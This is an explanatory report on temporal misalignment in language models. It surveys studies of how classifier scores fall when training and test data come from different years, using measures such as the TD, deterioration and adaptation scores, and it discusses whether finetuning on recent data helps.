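# Temporal misalignment in language models: what a time gap between training and test data costs, and whether finetuning on recent data closes it

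## What is temporal misalignment, and at which stages of training does it arise?

Temporal misalignment is a difference between the period a language model's training data comes from and the period of the text on which people test or use the model. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text. That text always dates from before the training, and users then bring the model questions, tweets and documents from afterwards. Every model in use therefore has some misalignment, and it grows for as long as nobody retrains the model. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and about whether finetuning, a second and much smaller round of training, repairs it. (In AI safety "misalignment" usually refers to a system's goals. Here it concerns dates and nothing else.)

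The usual way of testing models hides the problem, because researchers split a dataset at random into training and test parts that cover the same dates. That is fair if all the examples come from one unchanging source, but Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, point out that a model in use receives later text, possibly from a different source. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) had already raised the problem in *Mind the Gap*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as their example. GPT-3's web training text covered 2016 to 2019, and several of the tasks OpenAI tested it on dated from 2014 to 2017.

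### From raw text to a tested classifier

A small classifier illustrates the stages. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) took tweets that US politicians posted from 2015 to 2020 and had a model predict from the text of each one whether its author was a Republican or a Democrat.

Building such a classifier begins with pretraining. Developers take a very large collection of text, hide the next word (or, for models such as Google's BERT, some words in the middle), and adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until it predicts the hidden words well. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody has to label the text. Developers don't choose the text to match politicians' tweets in topic or date.

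The next stage, which is optional, is continued pretraining, where the model is pretrained further on unlabelled text closer to the job, such as a few million tweets. This text can be closer in kind or closer in date, and the two are easy to confuse. *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) separates them by continuing the pretraining of some models on Reddit comments from a single month, and that of a control model on comments from the same forums spread over all 36 months of the data. Without the control, a benefit of training on Reddit comments of any age could be mistaken for a benefit of training on recent ones.

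In finetuning, the next stage, developers give the model tweets labelled with their authors' parties and adjust the parameters again until the predictions match the labels. The labelled set, about 120,000 tweets here, is tiny compared with the pretraining text, but this is the only stage at which the model is trained on party labels. Finally, the researchers test the model on tweets that were not used in training and whose authors' parties they know.

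A time gap can arise in pretraining or in finetuning. Suppose the pretraining text ends in 2018, the labelled tweets date from 2015, and the test tweets date from 2020. The pretraining gap, between the pretraining text and the test data, is two years, and the finetuning gap, between the labelled tweets and the test data, is five. Finetuning on labelled tweets from 2020 instead would close the finetuning gap but leave the pretraining gap unchanged. Continued pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 would narrow only the pretraining gap. Training data can also be newer than the test data, as when a model pretrained on text from 2022 is tested on tweets from 2015.

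Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, varied the two gaps independently. They pretrained models on web text with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, finetuned each model separately on each year of labelled data, and tested every finetuned model on every test year.

The pretraining gap is the harder of the two to measure. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the pretraining data contains no text, but a corpus that ends in December may contain little text from that month. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work finding that deployed models' effective cutoff is often earlier than the stated one. New web crawls also include many previously crawled addresses. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues use, only about 30 to 40 percent of page addresses had not appeared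 in an earlier crawl.

Today's chat models go through the same stages, but with different labelled data. After pretraining, and sometimes continued pretraining, developers run supervised finetuning on instructions paired with good answers, and then preference training, which pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. These examples need not involve tweets or parties, but a user can still ask the model which party's politician wrote a given tweet. If the model wasn't finetuned on labelled tweets, the temporal misalignment comes mostly from the time gap between its pretraining data and the tweet.

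### What changes in between

A gap would do no harm if nothing changed during it. Four things can change.

- The words and topics: the name "Kavanaugh" occurs nowhere in Röttger and Pierrehumbert's 2017 samples of political comments, and in about one comment in fifty in September 2018, with Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination in the news.
- The proportions of the labels: in the tweets that Luu and colleagues collected, Republican ones outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse held.
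- The relation between text and label: when Donald Trump fired his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, a user of a liberal-leaning Reddit forum professed sympathy for Tillerson and a user of a pro-Trump forum insulted him, where a year earlier a kind word for a member of Trump's cabinet would presumably have pointed the other way.
- The facts about the world: "Has the USA ever had a female Vice President?", an example from Lazaridou and colleagues, had a different right answer in 2020 than it has had since January 2021.

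Statistics has names for most of this. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the joint probability of a text X and its label Y. This factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), the chance of encountering a given text times the chance of a given label for that text. New words and topics change P(X). If P(Y|X) stays the same, this is covariate shift. The model receives tweets unlike the ones in its training data, but the right label for any particular tweet has not changed. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same tweet now has a different correct label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it is supposed to learn.

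Changes in label proportions can also do harm. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), here the way each party writes, stays the same, and adds that P(Y|X) may still change. For example, if Democrats use some phrase twice as often as Republicans do, and there are two Republican tweets for every Democratic one, a tweet with that phrase is equally likely to come from either party. If the proportions reverse, the probability that it comes from a Democrat rises to 80 percent, even though neither party has changed its vocabulary.

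New facts are formally another change in P(Y|X), with a question as the text and its answer as the label. They deserve separate discussion because recent text might supply the remedy directly. Newspapers report who the new vice-president is, but hardly any report which party a phrase is now associated with. The tweet classifier does not face the problem of changing facts, because the party an author belonged to at the time of a tweet never changes. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, consider only tasks with fixed labels like these, which excludes questions such as who runs a certain company. Medical answers, by contrast, can change, and *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes test sets of medical questions whose accepted verdicts change as new evidence comes in.

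Some differences between older and newer text come from platform rules and data collection rather than from changes in language or the world. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and Agarwal and Nenkova point out that tweets from 2018 are therefore longer and mention more people and places. Thomas and colleagues tracked three large web corpora from 2013 onwards and found the largest year-to-year change in their mix of subjects in 2017, the same year that Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three, widened its coverage.

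In real data these changes occur together. Luu and colleagues distinguish "task shift", a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, from "language shift", a change in usage that can make a pretrained model outdated regardless of the task. They think the two are difficult to separate and do not try to. So a fall in a classifier's score is good evidence that something changed, but rather poor evidence of which kind of shift caused it.

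### Three meanings of "recent corpora"

The advice to finetune on recent corpora can mean at least three different things, and whether it works depends on which one is meant.

Recent data can mean recent labelled examples, such as tweets from 2020 labelled with their authors' parties. These contain the new words, the new proportions and the new relation between text and party. The work of labelling varies a great deal, though. For the tweet classifier, one person marked the party of each politician, a second checked the list, and every tweet was given its politician's label. For recognising names in tweets, one of the tasks that Agarwal and Nenkova use, annotators had to read the tweets themselves, and the dataset has only 2,000 a year.

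Recent data can also mean unlabelled text, though training on it is, strictly speaking, continued pretraining rather than finetuning. Such text is plentiful. For each month, Röttger and Pierrehumbert had a million unlabelled news comments for continued pretraining and 20,000 labelled political comments for finetuning. The unlabelled text shows new words in use and may state new facts, but it doesn't show which labels go with which texts, so it can give only indirect evidence of how text relates to party.

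The last possibility is new text labelled by a model, which is called self-labelling. Agarwal and Nenkova finetune a model on old labelled data, use it to label newer text, and then finetune another model on the old human labels and the new machine labels together. For example, if a 2020 tweet contains an unfamiliar name among phrases typical of a party, the old model can often infer the party from the phrases, which gives the new model an example linking the name to the party. But if the relation between text and label has changed, the old model labels the new text by the old relation, and the new model is trained on those mistakes.

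Thomas and colleagues study recency separately for pretraining, continued pretraining and finetuning on expert labels, because an experiment on one of these stages gives little information about the other two.

### One phrase in two senses

The literature is harder to follow because papers use similar terms for different methods. Luu and colleagues use "temporal adaptation" to mean continued pretraining on unlabelled text from a chosen period. Röttger and Pierrehumbert use it the same way, and use "temporal fine-tuning" for labelled data. Agarwal and Nenkova's "temporal domain adaptation" covers any retraining on newer data, labelled or not. If one paper reports that temporal adaptation disappoints and another that it works well, their findings may still agree, because they may be describing different methods.

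Agarwal and Nenkova also distinguish between two comparisons that other authors often blur. One is to train a classifier on tweets from 2015 and test it on tweets from 2016, 2017 and so on, to see whether a fixed model gets worse. The other is to keep the 2020 test tweets fixed and train on later and later data, to see whether a newer model does better. In principle, a model could keep the same score for years while a retrained one overtook it. The table gives the terms this report uses from here on, beside the names that other authors use.

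| Term | Meaning | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Target period | The period from which the test or deployment data comes | "Target year" (Luu and colleagues) |
| Target-period finetuning | Finetuning on labelled examples from the target period | "Temporal fine-tuning" (Röttger and Pierrehumbert) |
| Continued pretraining | Further training of a pretrained model on unlabelled text, here text chosen by date | "Temporal adaptation" (Luu and colleagues) |
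| Self-labelling | A model trained on old labelled data labels new text, and training then uses both | One form of "temporal domain adaptation" (Agarwal and Nenkova) |
| Deterioration | The fall in a fixed model's score as the test data gets newer | "Temporal degeneration" (in work that *Asking For An Old Friend* surveys) |
| Adaptation gain | The rise in score on a fixed test set after retraining on more recent data | "Temporal domain adaptation" (Agarwal and Nenkova) |

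Luu and colleagues also summarize their comparisons with a temporal degradation (TD) score, the average number of points lost per time step between training and test data. They defined it for the finetuning gap, and Longpre and colleagues extended it to the pretraining gap.

### The scores themselves

The usual measure for classifiers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, commonly given on a scale from 0 to 100. For the label Republican, for example, precision is the share of tweets the model marked Republican that really were, and recall is the share of Republican tweets that the model marked. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of every class with equal weight, so a common class cannot dominate the result as it can with plain accuracy.

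ROUGE-L scores a machine's summary by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference summary, in the same order but with gaps allowed. A higher score is better.

Perplexity measures the language model itself, before it is applied to any task. It is the exponential of the model's average loss per word, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexities can be safely compared only between models tested on the same text. Lazaridou and colleagues found that some months in their data have longer documents, which raises perplexity for reasons unrelated to time. Agarwal and Nenkova stress that one cannot tell from a change in perplexity how much the score on any particular task will change.

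## How much do scores fall when the labelled training data and the test data come from different years?

Scores may not fall measurably or may fall almost to chance, depending on the task. Luu and colleagues finetuned a model on the oldest restaurant reviews in their data, and it predicted the star ratings of 2019 reviews as well as one finetuned on 2019 reviews. When they finetuned the same kind of model on politicians' tweets from 2015, it predicted the party behind a 2020 tweet about as accurately as a coin toss.

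### A grid of training years and test years

Experiments on this question go back at least to Huang and Paul (2018), *Examining Temporality in Document Classification*. They divided six document collections into time intervals, trained a classifier on each interval and tested it on all the others. The classifier was logistic regression on word counts, with no pretraining. Scores were generally highest when the training and test intervals matched. For sentences from US party platforms between 1948 and 2016, which the classifier had to label Republican or Democratic, F1 fell by as much as 40 points between intervals. For tweets about flu vaccination, it fell by 4.9 points on average.

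On Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants, by contrast, scores rose over the years. Huang and Paul suspect that people had begun to write reviews in a way that makes the sentiment easier to detect. When one model is tested on successive years, a change in the difficulty of the test affects the score in the same way as a change in how well the model suits the data, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

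Luu and colleagues avoid the problem by holding the test set fixed and changing the date of the training data. They finetuned GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and saw similar patterns in preliminary runs with BERT and RoBERTa. Their eight tasks come from four domains: Twitter, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. Each task has dated examples spanning at least five years, which they divided into periods with roughly the same number of training examples. They finetuned each model on a single period, so that none had the advantage of more data, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. They measured macro-F1 on seven of the tasks and ROUGE-L on the eighth, summarization.

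Every run uses the same pretrained model, so for any one test set the pretraining gap is constant and only the finetuning gap varies.

### The TD score, worked through

A grid of scores for eight tasks is hard to take in, so Luu and colleagues reduce each one to a single number, the TD score. They start from the loss for one pair of periods:

D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

Here S(t′→t) is the score of a model finetuned on period t′ and tested on period t, and S(t→t) is the score of a model finetuned and tested on period t. The part before the sign term is the number of points lost because the training and test periods differ. The sign term is +1 when the training data is newer than the test data and −1 when it is older.

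Without the sign term, a fitted line can miss the effect of a time gap. Suppose a model loses five points for every year of mismatch, in either direction, and the test set dates from the middle of a five-year span. The losses for the five training years are then 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and the best straight line through them is flat, as if dates made no difference. With the sign term, the numbers become −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, and the slope is the correct five points a year.

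The TD score for one test period is the size of that slope, found by ordinary least squares:

TD(t) = | Σ (D(t′→t) − D̄)(t′ − m) / Σ (t′ − m)² |

The sums run over the training periods t′. D̄ is the mean of the D values, and m is the mean of the training periods. The task's final score is the average of TD(t) over all the test periods.

On political tweets from 2020, a model finetuned on 2015 data scores 48.4 and one finetuned on 2020 data scores 78.0, a loss of 29.6 points over five years, or about 5.9 a year. On tweets from 2015, a model finetuned on 2020 data scores 45.8 and one finetuned on 2015 data scores 91.4, a loss of about 9.1 points a year. The mean of the two rates is 7.5 points a year. The published figure, which also uses the years in between, is 7.72.

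The 2015 model scored a macro-F1 of 48.4 on tweets from five years later, which suggests it could no longer usefully tell the parties apart. If one party wrote twice as many of the test tweets as the other, tossing a coin for each tweet would give about 49.

The table covers all eight tasks. The two middle columns show the points lost at the extremes of each grid, and the last column shows the TD score.

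| Task | Dates of the data | Trained on oldest, tested on newest | Trained on newest, tested on oldest | TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 2015–2020 | 29.6 | 45.6 | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article (Fox News, New York Times or Washington Post) | 2009–2016 | 35.8 | 22.8 | 5.46 |
| Summarizing a news article (ROUGE-L) | 2009–2016 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 1.38 |
| Conference of an AI paper (AAAI or ICML) | 2009–2020 | 13.0 | 7.0 | about 1.1 |
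| Framing of a news article (15 kinds) | 2009–2016 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| Type of a name in a tweet (person, organization or location) | 2014–2019 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| Type of a scientific term in an abstract | 1980–2016 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 0.67 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2013–2019 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.26 |

The figure for AI conferences is an estimate from the two loss columns: ten points on average, over nine years.

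The TD scores are not quite comparable, because the periods have different lengths. Tweets and Yelp reviews are grouped by single years, news by pairs of years, and AI papers by groups of three, while the oldest period for scientific terms covers two decades. Luu and colleagues describe the unit sometimes as a year and sometimes as a time period. The numbers fit a year better. Publisher classification loses 29 points on average between 2009–2010 and 2015–2016, which is 4.9 a year or 9.8 per two-year period, and its published TD is 5.46. If TD is per year, a task whose data span many years can have a low TD and still lose many points overall. Scientific terms have the second-lowest TD of the eight tasks, yet a model trained on abstracts from 1980 to 1999 loses 15 points on those from 2010 to 2016.

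Even a small TD can matter. The top three systems on the news summarization leaderboard were within one ROUGE-L point of each other, so a TD of 1.38 is larger than the gap between first and third place.

Scores also fall when the training data is newer than the test data. A model finetuned on recent news summarizes old articles worse than a model finetuned on old news does, and this gap is wider than the reverse gap on recent articles. Luu and colleagues note that earlier research had found weak performance on documents decades or centuries old, whereas here a few years were enough. The benefit therefore comes from matching the dates of the training and test data, not from using recent data.

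### Why some tasks lose so much more than others

Scores may fall because the proportions of the labels change over time. Luu and colleagues compared the label distribution in each period with that in the first and found notable drift in three tasks: political tweets, AI conferences and news framing. The political tweets went from mostly Republican in 2015 to mostly Democratic in 2020. A model finetuned on the 2015 tweets would tend to answer "Republican" in doubtful cases, which would be wrong more often on the 2020 tweets.

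But changes in label proportions cannot be the main cause of the losses. Publisher classification has the second-largest loss, even though Luu and colleagues discarded articles until the three publishers had equal shares. News framing has a large drift in labels but loses less than a point a year.

Arithmetic on the political tweets supports the same conclusion. A classifier that recognizes 94 percent of Republican tweets and 89 percent of Democratic ones has a macro-F1 of 91.4 when there are two Republican tweets to every Democratic one. GPT-2 scored the same on 2015 tweets after finetuning on 2015 data. If the proportions reverse but each party writes exactly as before, the classifier scores 89.9. A weaker classifier would lose somewhat more, perhaps five points if it started in the high seventies. Both losses are far below 30 points, so most of the actual drop has to come from a change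 in what each party's tweets look like.

Changing vocabulary is another possible cause of the drop. Luu and colleagues listed the 10,000 most frequent words in each period and counted how many each pair of periods shared. The overlap shrinks as the periods move apart, except in the Yelp reviews, where it hardly changes. The correlation between overlap and performance is 0.84 for political tweets and 0.14 for Yelp ratings. This is suggestive, but anything else that drifted steadily over the same years would also correlate with the scores.

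Names make up a good part of the new vocabulary, and Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020) had already studied them in *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*. They labelled the people, organizations and locations mentioned in 2,000 tweets from each year from 2014 to 2019, trained a separate model on each of the first five years, and tested each model on 2019. (The name-typing task in the table uses this dataset.) Every model used word representations learned entirely from text written before 2014, so again only the age of the labelled data varied.

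When Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro tested models on tweets from 2019, using the simpler of their two kinds of word representation, F1 on organizations rose from 41.6 for a model trained on 2014 tweets to 56.3 for one trained on 2018 tweets. On people it rose only from 74.5 to 79.4. This is a little surprising, since of the three types, people's names had the least overlap between the training tweets and those of 2019. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro take this as a sign that the models had learned the contexts in which people's names appear and didn't need to have seen the names themselves. Part of the benefit of recent labels comes from the phrasing around names, because newer training data helped even with names that occur nowhere in it. The model trained on 2014 tweets found 54 percent of such names in the 2019 test set, and the model trained on 2018 tweets found 64 percent. With richer, context-dependent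 representations the improvement was smaller, from 57 to 60 percent.

*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compares models on social media posts from inside and outside their training period. Outside it, scores fell by an average of 4.5 points for detecting hate speech, 2.4 for recognizing names, 1.7 for working out which entity a name refers to, and 0.8 for classifying topics. Sentiment analysis scores did not fall. The paper attributes the three largest losses to those tasks' dependence on particular people and events. Hate speech detection depends on them in this dataset because its collectors found the tweets by searching for specific events, so many of the tweets concern people who were in the news at the time.

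Sentiment classification scores are not always this stable. Lukes and Søgaard showed in 2018 that words can change polarity over the years, so a word that marked a favourable review in old data can become a less reliable sign of one later. The effect was strongest in classifiers that rely on a few highly predictive words. A pretrained model can use the whole review, which may be why the Yelp scores in the table barely change.

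None of this fully explains the gap between two tasks on the same platform, 7.72 for predicting party and 0.96 for classifying names. Luu and colleagues take it as evidence that misalignment lowers scores through the labelled data as well as through the pretraining text. That seems right, although the tweets differ too. Politicians wrote the first set, while celebrities, journalists and news organizations wrote the second. How long the link between a text and its label lasts also matters. "Finola" is a person's name in any year, but complaints about the president suggest a Republican author in 2015, when Barack Obama held the office, and a Democratic author in 2020, when Donald Trump did.

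Much of the change in loss must have been gradual, although that example suggests a single break in January 2017. If the change of president accounted for everything, each model's loss would jump once and then stay level, and the correlation between the signed loss D and the training year would be about 0.83. Luu and colleagues report 0.98, which means the relationship is nearly a straight line.

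### Is the political result inflated?

The loss of nearly eight points a year is far larger than on most of the other tasks, possibly because of how the dataset was built. Each tweet is labelled with its author's party, and Luu and colleagues left out independents, anyone who changed parties and anyone Twitter had suspended, including Trump. In describing the data, they don't mention keeping the same person's tweets from appearing in both the training and test sets.

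If the same politicians appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognizing who is writing. It can learn to link a senator's party to the slogan that ends her tweets all year, or to the three counties she keeps naming. This would raise the score of a model trained and tested on the same year, which the TD calculation uses as its baseline. It would help a model trained five years earlier less, because by the test year some of the politicians have left office and the others have new slogans. Part of the 7.72 would then come from turnover among politicians and their staff. The steady decline is consistent with that, since Congress changes a little at every election.

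How much this matters depends on the use. A model that recognizes the politicians now in office is better at classifying their tweets next month, and the TD score accurately measures how this benefit shrinks over time. The model has no such benefit on tweets from newly elected politicians or ordinary users. To measure the size of the effect, one would split the data by author and compute the TD score again.

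The within-interval scores for party platforms in Huang and Paul's grid may also be inflated, so the drop of up to 40 points there is not an independent check. The platforms have no individual authors, but the classifier worked on single sentences, and a random fifth of the sentences from each interval served as that interval's test set. Sentences from the same platform were therefore in both the training and test data. Publisher classification may have a similar problem, because a stock phrase at the foot of a newspaper's articles identifies the paper perfectly until the editors change it.

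Long finetuning might also explain the drop. On the classification tasks, Luu and colleagues finetuned for 50 passes over the data, long enough for a model to learn the quirks of one particular year. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) provide a fairly good check in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They finetuned Google's T5 on the same political tweets for only three passes. The TD score was 7 to 8 points a year for both the smallest version and one with three billion parameters, so neither long finetuning nor GPT-2's modest size explains the drop. Because the tweets are the same, this check doesn't settle the question about authors.

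The experiments also overstate the loss in ordinary practice, because few people would finetune on one old year and throw away the rest. Luu and colleagues expect models trained on several periods together to do better, but they kept to single periods because pooling would have made the effect of time harder to isolate. Nylund and colleagues tried pooling with the smallest T5 model. Finetuned on political tweets from all six years, it averaged 78.5 across the test years, while the best model finetuned on a single year averaged 71.0. Some of that improvement came from having more data, and some from the pool always including the target period.

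### What repeated measurements have found

Nylund and colleagues reran four of the eight tasks with T5, and scores fell again on each one. On the political tweets, the oldest training year was 2015 and the newest test year was 2020. The smallest T5 scored 59.0 on the 2020 tweets when finetuned on 2015 tweets, and 80.0 when finetuned on 2020 tweets. This loss of 21 points was smaller than GPT-2's loss of 30, and the T5 finetuned on 2015 tweets still did somewhat better than random guessing.

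They also tried to find where in the model the loss arises. They replaced the 2015 version's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, with those of the 2020 version, and its score on 2020 tweets did not change. When they replaced everything except the embeddings, the score rose to 79.9, almost the same as the 2020 version's. Finetuning for three passes may not change the embeddings much in any case. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an outdated classifier mainly lacks entries for new words. The loss arises in the layers that combine the words and produce a prediction from them.

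The decline was nearly linear from year to year at all three sizes of T5. Within a year, the pattern can be less regular. Huang and Paul found that a classifier of economic news lost around 10 points when its training and test articles came from different quarters of the year, as much as many of the tasks above lose in a decade. They found almost no seasonal effect for Yelp hotel reviews. Data labelled between January and March can therefore match the following January better than the summer in between, and measuring the gap only in years misses this.

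Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, used three of the tasks and T5 models finetuned on single years to separate the effect of label proportions from that of vocabulary. They calculated the difference between the average internal representations of texts from the training period and texts from the test period, and added a multiple of it to the representation of each new text. Positive multiples shift a text towards the test period and negative ones towards the training period. When they altered only the label proportions of the test data, positive multiples recovered the lost performance, whereas negative ones did so when they held the proportions constant and varied only the year.

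On the unaltered data, the best multiple was positive for political tweets and AI conferences, where the label proportions drift severely, and negative for news publishers, where they are balanced. By the reasoning of Shin and colleagues, shifting labels are the larger problem in the first two tasks and shifting vocabulary in the third. This inference is indirect, and the publisher result changed considerably when they replaced T5 with GPT-2. The repair raised average accuracy on political tweets only modestly, from 69.4 to 71.7 percent, about what one would expect if label proportions account for a few points of the loss and something else for the rest.

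*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a 2023 experiment by Stepanova and Ross on detecting misinformation, and compares an ordinary split of the data with a split by date. Macro-F1 was lower on the split by date, falling from 88.1 to 82.0 with two classes and from 73.7 to 67.3 with six. Micro-F1, which weights every example equally and so mostly reflects the common classes, fell by only 3.3 and 1.9 points, so most of the loss was in the rare classes. Scores on the split by date were still well above those in the original study, where the six-class model reached a macro-F1 of only 52. The implementation therefore affects the scores a good deal, even where it doesn't change the direction of the loss.

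*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) finds that performance on Bangla posts also falls between phases of a single event, Bangladesh's July Uprising. Vocabulary changed a lot between phases, while sentiment changed little. The most frequent words of any two phases had a Jaccard index (shared words as a fraction of all the words in either list) of 0.42 to 0.47, and seven of the ten comparisons of sentiment between phases showed a negligible difference. The paper attributes the fall in performance partly to this change in the data. That is plausible, but word counts also differ between two random halves of a small corpus, so the overlap between phases is only informative when compared with the overlap between two samples from the same phase.

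## Does a fixed model get worse with time, or does a newer one merely do better?

A fixed model can get worse without a newer one doing better, and a newer one can do better without the fixed model getting worse. Most of the losses in the previous section measure adaptation gain, since they compare an old model and a newer one on the same test data. Deterioration is the change in a single model's score from one year to the next, which is what someone who runs the same classifier for years sees. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that most earlier studies held the test year fixed, so they can measure only what retraining would gain, not whether a model in use is getting worse.

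Agarwal and Nenkova changed their answer between versions of their paper. In the 2021 preprint, which covered three tasks, they concluded that models built on pretrained representations do not deteriorate. In the 2022 journal version, they added a fourth task, on which such models do deteriorate, and they now say that whether models deteriorate depends on the task.

### Columns and rows

The labels in all four tasks stay correct however much time passes. One task is recognising names in the tweets that Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro labelled. Another is truecasing, or restoring capital letters to lowercased sentences, here from the *New York Times* of 1987 to 2004. The sentiment task is to decide whether an Amazon review from 2001 to 2018 gave more than three stars. The fourth task, added later, is to assign a *New York Times* article to one of eight subject areas, such as Sports or Arts, from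 its first 50 words.

Agarwal and Nenkova divided each dataset into six periods of equal size, using single years for the tweets and three-year blocks for the rest. They trained a model on each of the first five periods and tested it on every later one. They did not test any model on its own period, because 2,000 tweets a year are too few to split into training, development and test sets. Each score is an average over three runs.

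The result is a triangle of fifteen F1 scores for finding names in tweets with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text.

| Tested on | Finetuned on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Newest model minus oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 tweets | 67.48 | | | | | – |
| 2016 tweets | 69.41 | 72.02 | | | | +2.61 |
| 2017 tweets | 68.30 | 70.53 | 70.29 | | | +1.99 |
| 2018 tweets | 67.82 | 68.33 | 69.29 | 68.60 | | +0.78 |
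| 2019 tweets | 77.79 | 78.33 | 78.89 | 78.28 | 79.99 | +2.20 |

Each column of scores shows one fixed model tested on progressively newer tweets, so a drop down the column is deterioration. Each row shows models, ordered from oldest to newest, tested on the same tweets, so a rise along the row is adaptation gain. The last column gives the total rise from the oldest model in the row to the newest.

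Agarwal and Nenkova condense the triangle into two averages. With S(i→j) again standing for the score of a model finetuned on period i and tested on period j, they are:

Deterioration score = (1/N) Σ [S(i→j) − S(i→i+1)], over all models i and all test periods j after i+1

Adaptation score = (1/N) Σ [S(i→j) − S(s→j)], over all test periods j and all training periods i between s and j, where s is the oldest training period

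So the deterioration score compares each model with its own result in the first period after training, and a negative value means that the model got worse. The adaptation score compares each newer model with the oldest one on the same test set, and a positive value means that retraining helped. With six periods, N is 10 in both cases. (The printed formula has a single letter for the baseline of the deterioration score, as if it were one fixed period. Agarwal and Nenkova's text makes clear that it moves with the model, and their published figures come out only if it does.)

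They also report a version of each score that averages the steps between neighbouring periods. For deterioration, this version is less informative than it looks, because the intermediate scores in each column cancel when the steps are added up, leaving only the last score minus the first.

RoBERTa's published deterioration score of 3.2 is the average of ten differences, each between a model's score on the first year after its finetuning data and its score on a later year. The model finetuned on 2014 tweets scored 67.48 on the 2015 tweets, and its scores on the next four years differ from that by +1.93, +0.82, +0.34 and +10.31, which sum to 13.40. The differences sum to 1.13 for the 2015 model and 7.60 for the 2016 model, and the 2017 model has a single difference of 9.68, which brings the total to 31.81. The adaptation score instead compares models on the same test year, subtracting the 2014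 model's score from the scores of models finetuned on later years. On the 2018 tweets, the three later models scored 68.33, 69.29 and 68.60, which are 0.51, 1.47 and 0.78 above the 2014 model's 67.82. The ten differences across all test years sum to 13.92, for an average of 1.4.

The same calculations for GloVe give −1.3 for deterioration and 4.1 for adaptation. GloVe is an older representation that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, regardless of context. By these figures, a GloVe model gets slightly worse with age, while a RoBERTa model gets better.

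### One unusual test year

RoBERTa's improvement comes from the 2019 test year, shown in the bottom row of the triangle. Every RoBERTa model scored about ten points higher on the 2019 tweets than on the 2018 tweets. Of the ten differences in the deterioration score, the four that involve 2019 average +8.7 and the other six average −0.5. Without 2019, RoBERTa would show a very small loss with age instead of a gain.

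The table shows the same calculation for every representation that Agarwal and Nenkova tried on the tweets. ELMo is an early method that represents each word using the surrounding sentence, and the "random" model starts with no pretrained word representations.

| Representation | Deterioration score, all years | Without 2019 tests | Adaptation score, all years | Without 2019 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
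| Random | −6.6 | −6.4 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| GloVe | −1.3 | −2.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| GloVe and ELMo | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| BERT | 2.7 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa | 3.2 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The adaptation scores barely change, because each comparison evaluates the old and new models on the same test set. If the 2019 tweets are easier, they are easier for both models. The deterioration scores for the three strongest representations, however, all change sign.

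The most likely reason for the jump is how Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro made the corpus. Two annotators marked each tweet and agreed on the whole tweet 78 percent of the time. Because 2019 was the test year, one of the two authors then checked every 2019 tweet and corrected it where necessary. They report that this did not affect their conclusions, which is reasonable for a study that tests only on 2019, but it does affect a comparison of 2019 with earlier years. When a model finds a name that the annotators missed, it is marked wrong. This should lower the scores of stronger models more, because annotation errors make up a larger share of their counted mistakes. The results fit this explanation. Between the 2018 and 2019 tests, the score of the random model finetuned on 2014 tweets fell by 2.7 points, while the GloVe model gained 3.0 and RoBERTa gained 10.0.

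The 2019 tweets also contain more names, 2,081 against 1,460 in 2018 and 1,262 in 2017. Agarwal and Nenkova similarly warn that, because of Twitter's longer character limit, measuring adaptation on 2018 tweets alone may give a far too optimistic estimate. But the longer limit does not explain the jump in 2019, since it applied throughout 2018, when most of the RoBERTa models did slightly worse than in 2017.

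Agarwal and Nenkova did not treat RoBERTa's improvement on names as established. They tested each score with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the ten differences centre on something other than zero. Neither RoBERTa's deterioration score nor GloVe's was statistically significant, but both adaptation scores were. The test overstates the evidence because it treats the ten differences as independent, although four of them share the 2019 tweets. The adaptation scores also varied randomly across the three training runs, from 0.7 to 1.9 for RoBERTa and from 2.5 to 7.0 for GloVe.

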